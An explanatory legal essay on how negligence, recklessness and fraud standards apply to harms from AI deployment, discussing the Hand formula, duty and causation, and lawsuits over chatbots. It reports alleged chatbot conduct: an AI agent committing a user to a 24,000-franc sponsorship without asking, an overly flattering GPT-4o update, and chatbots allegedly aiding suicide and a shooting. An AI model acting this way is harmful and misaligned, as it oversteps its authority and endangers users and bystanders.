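# Negligence, recklessness and fraud: how the legal standards compare when AI deployment causes harm

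## The terms: negligence, recklessness and fraud in civil and criminal law

Negligence, recklessness and fraud are three of the grounds on which a court can hold a person or company responsible for harm. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, whether or not the actor noticed the risk. Recklessness means going ahead despite a serious, unjustified risk that the actor knows about or, under some tests, that is obvious. A person commits fraud by making a false statement of material fact, knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true, so that someone else relies on it and suffers a loss. All three ideas are far older than computing, but courts and prosecutors now have to apply them to companies that build and release artificial intelligence (AI).

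Suppose a company releases a chatbot that gives a user dangerous medical advice, and the user dies. If the company was merely careless, the family can sue for compensation. If its managers knew of the danger and released the chatbot anyway, a jury may add punitive damages (money beyond compensation, to punish and deter), and a prosecutor may consider criminal charges. If the company also falsely told customers that doctors had checked the advice, it may face a fraud case too.

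### Tort and crime

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In the United States, judges have made most tort law case by case, and each state has its own version (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). A crime is an offence against the public, and legislatures define most crimes by statute.

A civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint that describes the injury and how the defendant caused it. According to the U.S. federal judiciary's guide *Civil Cases*, the plaintiff can ask for money or for an order that stops the harmful conduct. Individuals, businesses and government bodies can all be plaintiffs. Before trial, in a stage called discovery, the two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. A company's internal messages about safety often come to light during discovery.

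Only the government can start a criminal case. In federal court, a prosecutor presents the evidence to a grand jury, a panel of citizens who decide whether it is strong enough for a trial. A convicted defendant may face prison, a fine and restitution to the victims. More than 90 percent of defendants plead guilty, according to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, so most prosecutions end without a trial that might test how an old offence applies to a new technology.

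One event can lead to both a civil and a criminal case. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law*, a chapter of a law-school textbook, gives the example of a driver who causes serious harm and is both guilty of a crime and liable for negligence, in separate actions by different parties. An acquittal need not end the civil case, because the civil plaintiff has less to prove. The government can also pursue both civil and criminal action. On June 1, 2026, Florida's attorney general filed a civil suit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging deceptive practices and harm to residents. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, reports that the attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation of the company.

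### The three burdens of proof

The burden of proof is how confident a judge or jury must be before finding against the defendant. Most civil cases use preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a model instruction for federal juries in the western states, explains this as "more probably true than not true", so evidence that favours the plaintiff even slightly is enough. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute over overtime pay, that preponderance is the default in civil litigation. A heavier burden applies only if a statute or the Constitution requires one, or in a few unusual cases, such as when the government tries to take away someone's citizenship.

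Clear and convincing evidence is the intermediate burden of proof. Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.7 Burden of Proof*, jurors need a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable". This standard often applies in fraud cases. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), a case about confinement in a psychiatric hospital, that some jurisdictions require it for civil fraud because a wrong verdict would tarnish the defendant's reputation as well as cost money. Federal securities fraud is an exception and requires only a preponderance of the evidence. An investor who alleges under federal securities law that an AI company lied about its product may therefore have a lower burden than a customer who sues over the same lie under state law.

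Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A mistaken conviction does more damage than a mistaken award of money, so society takes on almost the whole risk of error. The three burdens of proof have no official percentages. In *Addington*, the justices said they knew of no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the differences between the burdens. They suspected that people understand the difference between the lightest and the heaviest better than they understand where the intermediate one falls.

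### The scale of fault

The law recognizes degrees of fault, which in criminal law depend largely on the defendant's state of mind. The usual American ranking comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute first produced in 1962 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 2.02 defines four mental states: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault, ranks below all four, and gross negligence ranks between ordinary negligence and recklessness.

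A driver with failing brakes can illustrate the whole scale. In each version below, her car hits the same pedestrian and causes the same injury.

In the first case, the driver had the brakes serviced the week before and had no sign of trouble. She did nothing wrong, so she owes nothing under a negligence rule. Under strict liability, she would have to pay anyway. American tort law applies strict liability only to a few activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals, and to some claims about defective products. Strict liability also exists in criminal law, within limits. *Mental States in Criminal Law* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) gives explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects.

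A driver whose brakes squeal for a week and who doesn't have them checked is negligent in the civil sense, even if the danger never occurred to her. A reasonable driver would have had them checked, because a check costs little compared with the danger.

If the pedal sinks to the floor for a month and she still gives it no thought, that looks like gross negligence, an extreme departure from reasonable care, which some states treat as close to recklessness. Criminal negligence begins at roughly the same point. Under the Code, a person acts negligently if he "should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and his failure to perceive it is a "gross deviation" from reasonable care. "Negligently" therefore means something worse in a criminal statute that follows the Code than in a tort claim. Her failure to think about squealing brakes would probably support a lawsuit but probably not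 a prosecution. The Congressional Research Service blurs the difference between the two standards by describing criminal negligence in terms of a reasonable person's ordinary caution.

Recklessness differs from criminal negligence in requiring awareness of the risk. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brakes could fail at any moment, and she drives through the town centre anyway. In the Code's words, she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Her disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Her reasons matter as well as the size of the risk. If she were driving slowly to a hospital with a dying passenger, she might not be reckless, even with the same brakes and the same warning.

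Recklessness is less settled in civil law. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the case law, defines it much as the Code does, but Rapp argues in *The Wreckage of Recklessness* that courts have been unable to interpret the definition's key elements consistently. Some courts find recklessness where the risk was obvious, even if the defendant did not know of it.

A driver who lets a car with no brakes roll down a steep street into a crowded crossing acts knowingly, because she is aware that harm is practically certain, even if she doesn't want to hurt anyone. If she is aiming at a pedestrian, she acts purposely. Tort law treats both as intentional wrongs, such as battery.

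Under section 2.02, proof of a higher mental state also satisfies a lower one, so a prosecutor who needs only recklessness can win by showing knowledge. If a statute does not specify a mental state, the prosecutor must show at least recklessness, so negligence is a crime only where the legislature has made it one. A person also counts as knowing a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. A driver who is almost sure that the mechanic's letter contains bad news therefore still counts as knowing it if he throws the letter away unopened.

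The Code has no legal force, but it influenced thirty-four state enactments, according to a count cited in *Mens Rea* (Foster, 2021), a report to Congress on the mental states that crimes require. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* lists the same four mental states in almost the same words, with "intentionally" in place of "purposely". Congress never adopted the scheme. A commission that reported in 1971 found 78 different mental-state terms in the main title of federal criminal law, and federal judges still have to work out what the terms mean one statute at a time, sometimes using the Code as a guide. Federal crimes of negligence are uncommon, but Foster gives a water pollution statute as an example.

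### Why fraud is not a further step

Fraud falls outside this scale, although its definition also uses "knowingly" and "recklessly". In a fraud case, these words describe the speaker's attitude to the truth of a statement, rather than to a physical danger as in the driver's case. Lawyers call the guilty form of that attitude scienter.

Suppose the car's owner sells it and tells the buyer that the brakes are new, knowing that they are ten years old. The buyer has the car towed to a garage, learns the truth and never drives it. Nobody was ever at risk of injury, but the buyer paid too much for the car and has a good claim for fraud. The driver who ignored her mechanic put everyone in the town centre in danger but defrauded no one, because she made no statement about her brakes to anyone.

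An AI company that tests its model with great care can still defraud investors by inflating the results. If a company instead publishes every alarming test result but releases the model anyway, it could face a claim of recklessness even though it never lied.

The same case can involve both fraud and negligence or recklessness. If a company tells a hospital that its diagnostic model passed a safety trial, and no trial took place, the false statement may be fraud, and failing to run the trial may be negligent or reckless. The hospital, which relied on the statement, and a patient whom the model misdiagnosed might then bring different claims. An honest but careless misstatement is not fraud, though other civil claims may cover it.

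### The standards side by side

State rules differ in detail, so the entries below give the usual position.

| Standard | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove about the act | What they must prove about the mind | Who can bring the case | Burden of proof | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability (civil) | Harm from an activity or product that the rule covers | Nothing | Injured person | Preponderance | Compensation |
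| Negligence (civil) | Harm through a lack of reasonable care | Nothing about actual awareness | Injured person, sometimes a government body | Preponderance | Compensation |
| Gross negligence (civil) | Harm through an extreme departure from reasonable care | Often nothing; in some states, something close to recklessness | Injured person, sometimes a government body | Preponderance for compensation | Compensation; in some states, punitive damages |
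| Recklessness (civil) | Harm from a serious, unjustified risk | Awareness of the risk or, under some tests, that it was obvious | Injured person, sometimes a government body | Preponderance for compensation; often clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages | Compensation and possibly punitive damages |
| Criminal negligence | Conduct or harm that a statute covers, such as a death, and a gross departure from reasonable care | That the defendant should have noticed the risk | Government only | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fine, restitution or, for individuals, prison |
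| Recklessness (criminal) | Conduct or harm that a statute covers, and a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | Conscious disregard of the risk | Government only | Beyond reasonable doubt | As above, usually with heavier sentences |
| Fraud (civil) | A false statement of material fact, reliance on it and loss | Knowledge that it was false or, under many rules, recklessness about its truth | Person who relied on it; under some statutes, a government body | Preponderance, or clear and convincing evidence in some states | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages |
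| Fraud (criminal) | Deception of the kind that the statute forbids, not always with an actual loss | Usually knowledge and an intent to deceive | Government only | Beyond reasonable doubt | Fine, restitution or, for individuals, prison |

### Who the defendant might be

An injury that involves AI may have several possible defendants. The developer trains the model, and the deployer puts it into use in a product or service. One company may do both, or a hospital may deploy a model that it bought from someone else. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines the liability of each and points out that the people they harm differ in how much control they had. A driver chooses to use a self-driving car, while a hospital patient may not know that AI is involved. Executives can also be defendants. When the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character Technologies,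 she also named its two founders and Google. Rinkerman reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a number of her claims proceed, without deciding whether the allegations were true. A user who uses a model to cause harm, for example by having it write a computer worm, is an obvious defendant too, but van der Merwe and colleagues think it plausible that a developer who released the model without reasonable safeguards would also be liable. The model itself is not a possible defendant, because the Code defines a "person" as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or other association.

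## Testing for negligence: duty, reasonable care and the cost of precautions

To win a negligence case, a plaintiff has to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it by taking less than reasonable care, and so caused an injury that the law compensates. The judge decides whether there was a duty, and the jury usually decides whether it was breached. A company that wins on duty can end the case before discovery, while its internal messages are still private.

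Most negligence cases involve no dispute about duty. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, by the law professor Bryan Choi (2024), says that modern judges define duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The duty doesn't depend on a contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably endanger, so a patient can sue over a faulty diagnostic model without having heard of the developer. The duty mainly covers bodily injury and property damage. Courts often dismiss claims for purely financial losses, such as lost profits, and leave them to contract law.

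### Creating a risk and failing to stop someone else

Duty is harder to establish when another person's act directly causes the harm. Judges have long distinguished between creating a risk, such as by leaving a loaded gun on a park bench, and failing to prevent one. In most states, a passer-by has no duty to rescue a drowning stranger. For the same reason, people ordinarily have no duty to prevent someone else's crime, even if a phone call would have been enough. The main exceptions are for defendants who made the danger worse or who have a special relationship with the wrongdoer or the victim, as a jailer has with a prisoner.

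The best-known special-relationship case is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out who she was. Campus police detained Poddar at the psychologist's request but let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tatiana Tarasoff or her family, and about two months later he killed her. The California Supreme Court held that if a therapist knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person, which might mean warning them or calling the police.

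Other states have adopted, narrowed or rejected this rule. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court refused to impose it on a psychiatrist, partly because violence is hard to predict. Florida's legislature has since made psychiatrists report certain specific threats to the police.

A woman suing OpenAI in California as Jane Doe has a claim like the one in *Tarasoff*. She alleges that a ChatGPT user harassed and threatened her, and that the company failed to act on reports of abuse or to warn the people identified as targets in his chat logs. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, describes one of her claims as negligent entrustment, the theory used against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. Under this theory, OpenAI had to take care in deciding whether to "provide, restore, or continue access" for users it knew or should have known were dangerous. This theory helps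 Doe because handing someone a dangerous tool counts as creating a risk, so she doesn't have to show that OpenAI was in the position of a therapist.

### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded five at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI and Phoenix Ikner, the man charged with the shooting, in federal court on May 10, 2026. Her suit was at least the second in the United States to accuse OpenAI of facilitating a mass shooting, according to Claims Journal (2026). Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliates in August, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026). Two more complaints, Askins's and Mall's, both titled *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, also name Sam Altman as a defendant.

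Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner talked to ChatGPT for months before the attack, that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs and explained how to operate them, and that anyone who had read the conversations together would have realized what he was planning. It also alleges that the system never passed the conversations to a human reviewer. Joshi gives two grounds for a duty. The first is that a company that distributes a product must take reasonable care towards anyone it might foreseeably endanger, including bystanders. The second is that OpenAI's parent nonprofit took on a duty to the public when it committed itself to developing AI safely for all of humanity. This second ground looks weak because a mission statement is far less specific than the undertakings that usually give a volunteer a duty of care. Those are particular protective services, such as a lifeguard patrol,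 that somebody relies on or that make matters worse when done badly.

OpenAI denied any wrongdoing, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. It has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and owed nobody a warning that might have stopped him (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Joshi has also responded to a free-speech defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The motion to dismiss appeared to be still pending in early December 2026.

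OpenAI's reply is strong if the case is about failing to stop a criminal. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* was treating one patient and had already concluded that the man was dangerous. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, and Joshi's own complaint is that no human looked at this user's conversations. A court would have to base a duty to warn on what the company should have noticed, which goes further than the California court did in *Tarasoff*. A Florida appeals court refused to go even as far as the California court.

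The reply is weaker if the case is about creating a risk. On that view, the wrong is releasing a product that would help with an attack, and OpenAI did not need to know about Ikner in particular, just as someone who leaves a gun on a bench does not need to know who will pick it up. Choi writes that the precise manner of injury doesn't matter if the company should have foreseen harm of that general kind. But courts can still reject a broad duty for policy reasons. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability socially undesirable. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns.

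English law would probably give Joshi less help. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of barristers, solicitors and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has issued a legal statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the panel thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general-purpose the AI, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be. ChatGPT is highly general-purpose, so Joshi would need to argue that its developer could and should have prevented the misuse.

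### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Federal judge Anne Conway had already applied Florida's duty rule to a chatbot in May 2025, when she ruled on a motion to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit against Character Technologies. Garcia sued after the suicide of her teenage son, Sewell. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would give a remedy for them.

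Character Technologies argued that it had no special relationship with the boy and so no duty to prevent him from harming himself. Garcia conceded that the company never had physical custody of him, but her lawyers argued that its control over the chatbot was enough to create such a relationship. The judge observed that they had cited no authority for that, but she found a duty on other grounds. In *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a case about a worker whose trenching machine hit a buried power cable, the Florida Supreme Court held that a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". The defendant must also be in a position to control the risk. Garcia had made many allegations that the company knew its product was dangerous. The judge reasoned that by releasing it to the public, the defendants had created a foreseeable risk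 that they could control.

The judge allowed most of the tort claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

The ruling helps Joshi because it rests on the risk a company creates by releasing a chatbot, and Florida's rule does not require the defendant to know who will be hurt. But the ruling does not bind the judge in her case, and Sewell was a user who harmed himself, while Ikner is accused of shooting other people. The law professor Eric Goldman, a sceptic of such suits, warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Garcia's may turn out to be "false hope" for plaintiffs.

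No jury tested Garcia's allegations. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle. The company behind the chatbot later declared bankruptcy, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. The case therefore produced a reasoned opinion on duty but no guidance on how much care a chatbot company has to take.

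### The Hand formula

Once there is a duty, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, given what it knew or should have known at the time. Driving at night is risky but not negligent, while speeding at night on a winding residential road probably is. The policy group Fathom gives this example in its newsletter, fathomai, and says courts consider how likely the harm was, how severe it would be, and how burdensome more precautions would have been.

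Judge Learned Hand put these three factors into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge called the *Anna C* had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with a cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to save her. To decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board, Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss if it happened (L). Omitting a precaution is negligent when

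B < P × L

In practice, P has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm. Paying an attendant who could not have saved the barge would have prevented no loss, however likely the barge was to sink. The useful comparison is therefore between the cost of one more precaution and the expected loss it avoids.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that has a 3% chance of causing a $2 billion harm. Delaying the release for further testing and repairs would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 1%. That reduction of two percentage points would lower the expected loss by $40 million (2% of $2 billion). Because the delay would cost less than the expected loss it avoids, a company that skips it is negligent under Hand's test.

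Now suppose that a second delay would cost another $20 million and cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%. It would avoid only $10 million of expected loss, so the company may go ahead without it. Assessing the two delays together would hide this, because together they cost $40 million and avoid $50 million, even though all of the surplus comes from the first.

The arithmetic is easy once everyone agrees on P, and in a lawsuit over a new AI model they won't. For the first delay, the break-even point is a reduction of one percentage point, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million. The answer depends on whose estimate the jury accepts:

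| Estimate | Chance of harm without the delay | Chance with the delay | Expected loss avoided | Is a $20 million delay due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figures above | 3% | 1% | $40 million | Yes |
| The plaintiff's expert | 9% | 3% | $120 million | Yes |
| The company's expert | 0.6% | 0.2% | $8 million | No |
| An expert who doubts that testing helps much | 3% | 2.5% | $10 million | No |

The first three rows assume that the delay removes two-thirds of the risk, so reasonable care requires the delay whenever the starting risk is above 1.5%. The last row has the same starting risk as the first, but the company wins because the delay would have reduced it so little. A plaintiff therefore needs evidence of how much the precaution would have reduced the risk, as well as evidence of the risk itself. Because she has the burden of proof, she loses on that precaution if the jurors cannot tell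 whether the reduction was more or less than one percentage point.

Larger harms make the problem worse. If the loss (L) is $2 trillion, reasonable care requires a $20 million precaution that lowers the probability of harm by one in 100,000. No test of a model can measure a difference that small, so the jury would have to choose between experts' judgements.

The burden of precautions, B in Hand's formula, can also be contentious because it includes what other people lose. A developer could argue, for example, that delaying a medical model would deprive patients of better diagnoses. Courts rarely include the formula in jury instructions and usually tell jurors only to decide what a reasonable person would have done. The formula is more useful to lawyers organizing an argument, or to a board checking a decision before release, than to jurors as a calculation.

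### What counts as evidence of reasonable care

Nobody can look up P, the probability of harm, so both sides usually turn to evidence they can document, such as industry custom. If every other developer tests whether its model will help with biological weapons and one does not, the jury will want to know why. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence.

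Departing from industry custom is stronger evidence of negligence than following it is evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, which would have picked up storm warnings in time for them to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios, so the defendant had followed custom. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, still found the tugs unseaworthy. He reasoned that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt an inexpensive and available device, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

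That limit matters for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, because only a handful of companies set the custom and they are racing each other. If they all cut their testing from months to days, that would become the custom, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a jury could still find all of them negligent. Choi adds that a reasonable developer need not adopt new research that is not yet well established in practice. A plaintiff's expert who points to a promising safety method therefore has to show that it was ready to use, as radio was in 1928.

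Breach of a safety statute can be stronger evidence. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, it can replace proof of carelessness if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from this sort of harm. Garcia relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16, and the judge let the claim proceed because neither side had yet properly argued whether the chatbot's messages did that. California's SB 53 now requires frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents, as Yao (2026) notes in *Acting with AI*, but no court has settled whether breaking it would prove negligence in a private suit. Unless the legislature provides otherwise, courts typically treat compliance with a statute as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

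Expert witnesses tell the jury which precautions were known and feasible at the time. In Joshi's case, they would probably argue about the safeguards she lists as missing, which include filters on prompts and answers, detection of dangerous intent across many conversations, human review of threats, outside audits and pauses in releases. She also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that OpenAI helped develop and already uses on ChatGPT, so her expert would have to show that the company did it badly.

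A company's own safety framework can also be evidence against it. In most states a company's internal rules don't set the legal standard, because if they did, a company could protect itself by promising less. But if a company breaks its own rules, a jury may still infer that it knew what care required. Joshi alleges that OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days, removed from its Preparedness Framework a requirement to test fine-tuned models, and gave METR, an outside evaluator, less time with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, attributes the shorter tests to better methods.

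The dates weaken some of this evidence. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini the day before the shooting, when Ikner had allegedly already been talking to ChatGPT for months. Joshi also cites an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI shipped on April 25 despite testers' doubts and later withdrew as a mistake, but the attack had happened eight days before that release. A jury might take these episodes as signs that OpenAI was careless, but they are poor evidence about the models Ikner mostly used. Joshi's allegation that people inside OpenAI warned of GPT-4o's manipulative style in 2024, before its release, fits the timeline better.

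### Whether there is a standard to breach

AI companies can object that a jury has no standard for judging their conduct. Nobody has settled how much testing a frontier model needs, or which results should stop a release. Choi, who favours negligence liability, concedes much of this. Attempts to define reasonable software development have failed for decades. Rival camps favour different approaches, and there is little evidence that any of them is safer. The U.S. government's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", and its drafters acknowledged that experts do not agree on how to measure the risks.

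He still thinks negligence can work, partly because commercial AI developers use similar methods and form a fairly small community, so they may come to agree on good practice. If they don't, he suggests the customary-care standard that courts apply to doctors. A doctor who follows a recognized school of thought has taken due care, even if most doctors disagree with it. Developers could likewise follow different practices, but their experts would have to tell a court what the custom is. A company could still be liable for obviously unacceptable practices.

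Choi's argument for negligence is stronger than his argument for customary care. Medicine has licensing boards, long training and a duty to the patient, which help keep its customs safe. AI developers have nothing comparable, and they have commercial reasons to settle on weak customs. Deferring to those customs would give up the protection of *The T.J. Hooper* in the industry where it may be most needed.

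The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more confident in existing law and rejects the idea that AI has created a legal vacuum. It thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm an AI causes when acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much would depend on the system's capabilities and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have. A business that ignored the warnings supplied with a system might recover less, because English courts can reduce damages for the claimant's own fault. The taskforce's statement is a forecast by well-placed lawyers. It is not binding, and English judges have decided few AI cases. It also leaves open the hardest question, what counts as reasonable skill and care, because the taskforce expects the answer to change with the technology.

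Some failures are easy to judge even without a settled standard. Yao describes a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it committed him to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which developers would have to build in checks on an agent's authority, confirmation steps and detailed logs. Asking the user before spending that much money takes almost no effort, so Hand's test clearly requires it. A negligence suit might still fail on other grounds, because the man's loss was purely financial. It is much harder to judge whether a company should have tested for six weeks or ten, and the objection is a serious one in such cases.

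Fathom worries that a jury of non-experts may have to decide whether a company chose the right tests ten years earlier, when the field was young, and that by then the verdict will give developers little guidance on what to do next. The law requires jurors to ignore hindsight, and they manage comparable questions about surgery and aircraft, but Fathom is right about the lack of guidance. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the vast majority of viable tort claims settle before judgment, as Garcia's did, so precedents on reasonable care may arrive slowly.

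### How a design-defect claim compares

Plaintiffs often add a product liability claim, which directs the jury's attention to the product instead of the company's behaviour. A design can be defective because the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or because its risks outweigh its benefits, and Joshi pleads both tests. The second test is close to Hand's formula, so her argument that safer designs were feasible and that the potential harms outweighed the burden of precautions is much the same as the one she would make to prove negligence. Choi observes that notions of reasonableness now govern most of product liability law, although people often call it strict. It differs most clearly from negligence under the consumer-expectations test, where a developer could lose even if its engineers had done everything a reasonable team would do. But the plaintiff must also show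 that the AI is a "product", and American courts have mostly declined to treat software as one when it isn't part of a physical object. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway treated the chatbot app as a product only so far as the claims arose from its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not from the ideas or expressions in its messages. A new European Union directive avoids most of this dispute by expressly treating software as a product. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

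## Linking the company's conduct to the injury

A careless company is liable only for injuries that its carelessness caused. The plaintiff must prove factual cause, meaning that the injury would not have happened if the company had taken reasonable care. She must also prove proximate cause, which limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the wrongful conduct. Claims for defective products also require proof of causation.

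### Factual cause

The usual method is the but-for test, under which the plaintiff must prove that the injury would not have happened but for the company's fault. If the fault was leaving out a safeguard, the jury has to imagine the same chatbot with the safeguard added. It is easy to make the mistake of imaginining a world without the chatbot instead. For example, parents who argue that ChatGPT should have ended a conversation with their son must prove that he would be alive if it had done so, not just that he would be alive if ChatGPT did not exist.

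The civil burden of proof makes this harder, because each family must show that causation is more likely than not. Suppose that ten users died after conversations in which a safeguard was missing, and that it would have saved four of them, but nobody knows which four. For each family, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented the death is 40%, so on these figures alone all ten families lose. If it would have saved six, all ten might win. Evidence about the individual, such as a chat log in which the user hesitates and the chatbot talks him out of asking for help, can raise the probability above 50% even when the group figures put it lower.

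An injury can have several factual causes. California juries decide whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor", which must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. A defendant must also take the victim as he was. If a user was already depressed and the chatbot's encouragement tipped him into suicide, his depression does not excuse the company. But the depression does help the company if it shows that he would have died without the chatbot's encouragement.

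### Proximate cause and later human acts

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's current summary of tort law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. If a company fails to test whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, poisoning from a wrong dose is within that risk. An injury from tripping over a kerb while reading the answer is outside it, even though the user would not have tripped without the chatbot.

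The same principle decides most cases in which somebody else acts between the company's carelessness and the injury. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around the city. Two teenagers raced to catch him, and one of them forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the contest was dangerous precisely in that it could lead young listeners to drive recklessly. A later act breaks the chain of causation if it is extraordinary, and lawyers then call it a superseding cause. California's model jury instructions require the defendant to prove, among other things, that it had no reason to expect the act and that the harm was different in kind from what it should have expected.

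Courts have traditionally been more willing to find that a later act breaks the chain of causation when that act is suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition in which the person could not control the impulse to kill himself. His choice breaks the chain, however, if he understood what he was doing and could have stopped. Plaintiffs in California have to address this distinction, at least when they allege only negligence, although psychiatrists may doubt that anyone can sort suicides this way.

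### The suicide and delusion suits in San Francisco

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. They allege that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law-journal article. Fortune (2025) reported that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company prioritized keeping users engaged.

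OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. The company says the chatbot told Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he described suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it, Claims Journal reported. OpenAI also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The filing lists "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

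The earlier suicidal thoughts are OpenAI's best evidence on factual cause, since they suggest that he might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. The 100 referrals help both sides. They show that the chatbot did not simply encourage him, but they also suggest that the system detected the danger 100 times and continued the conversation, and they make it difficult to call the suicide unforeseeable.

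The complete chat logs matter most. OpenAI has given them to the court and says that the complaint quoted them selectively, according to 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Experts could also feed the same messages to an earlier model version, or to the same version with a rule that ends such conversations. They would need to repeat the test many times because a model's answers vary. If the earlier version usually refused and the later one usually helped, the change probably altered what Adam read. These tests can't show what he would have done after reading different answers, so the family would also need evidence from his messages to friends, his medical history and the people who knew him. Proof that the same information about methods was easy to find with a web search would weaken the claim that ChatGPT's information caused his death,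 but it would do little to weaken the claim that the chatbot encouraged him.

A newer suit avoids the problem of earlier illness. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died in April 2026. His father's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that he had no history of mental health problems, that ChatGPT led him unprompted into conversations about life as suffering, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If a jury accepts all this, it has few other explanations to consider. But the lawyers' summary is not evidence, and the lack of a known history can also mean that nobody noticed a problem.

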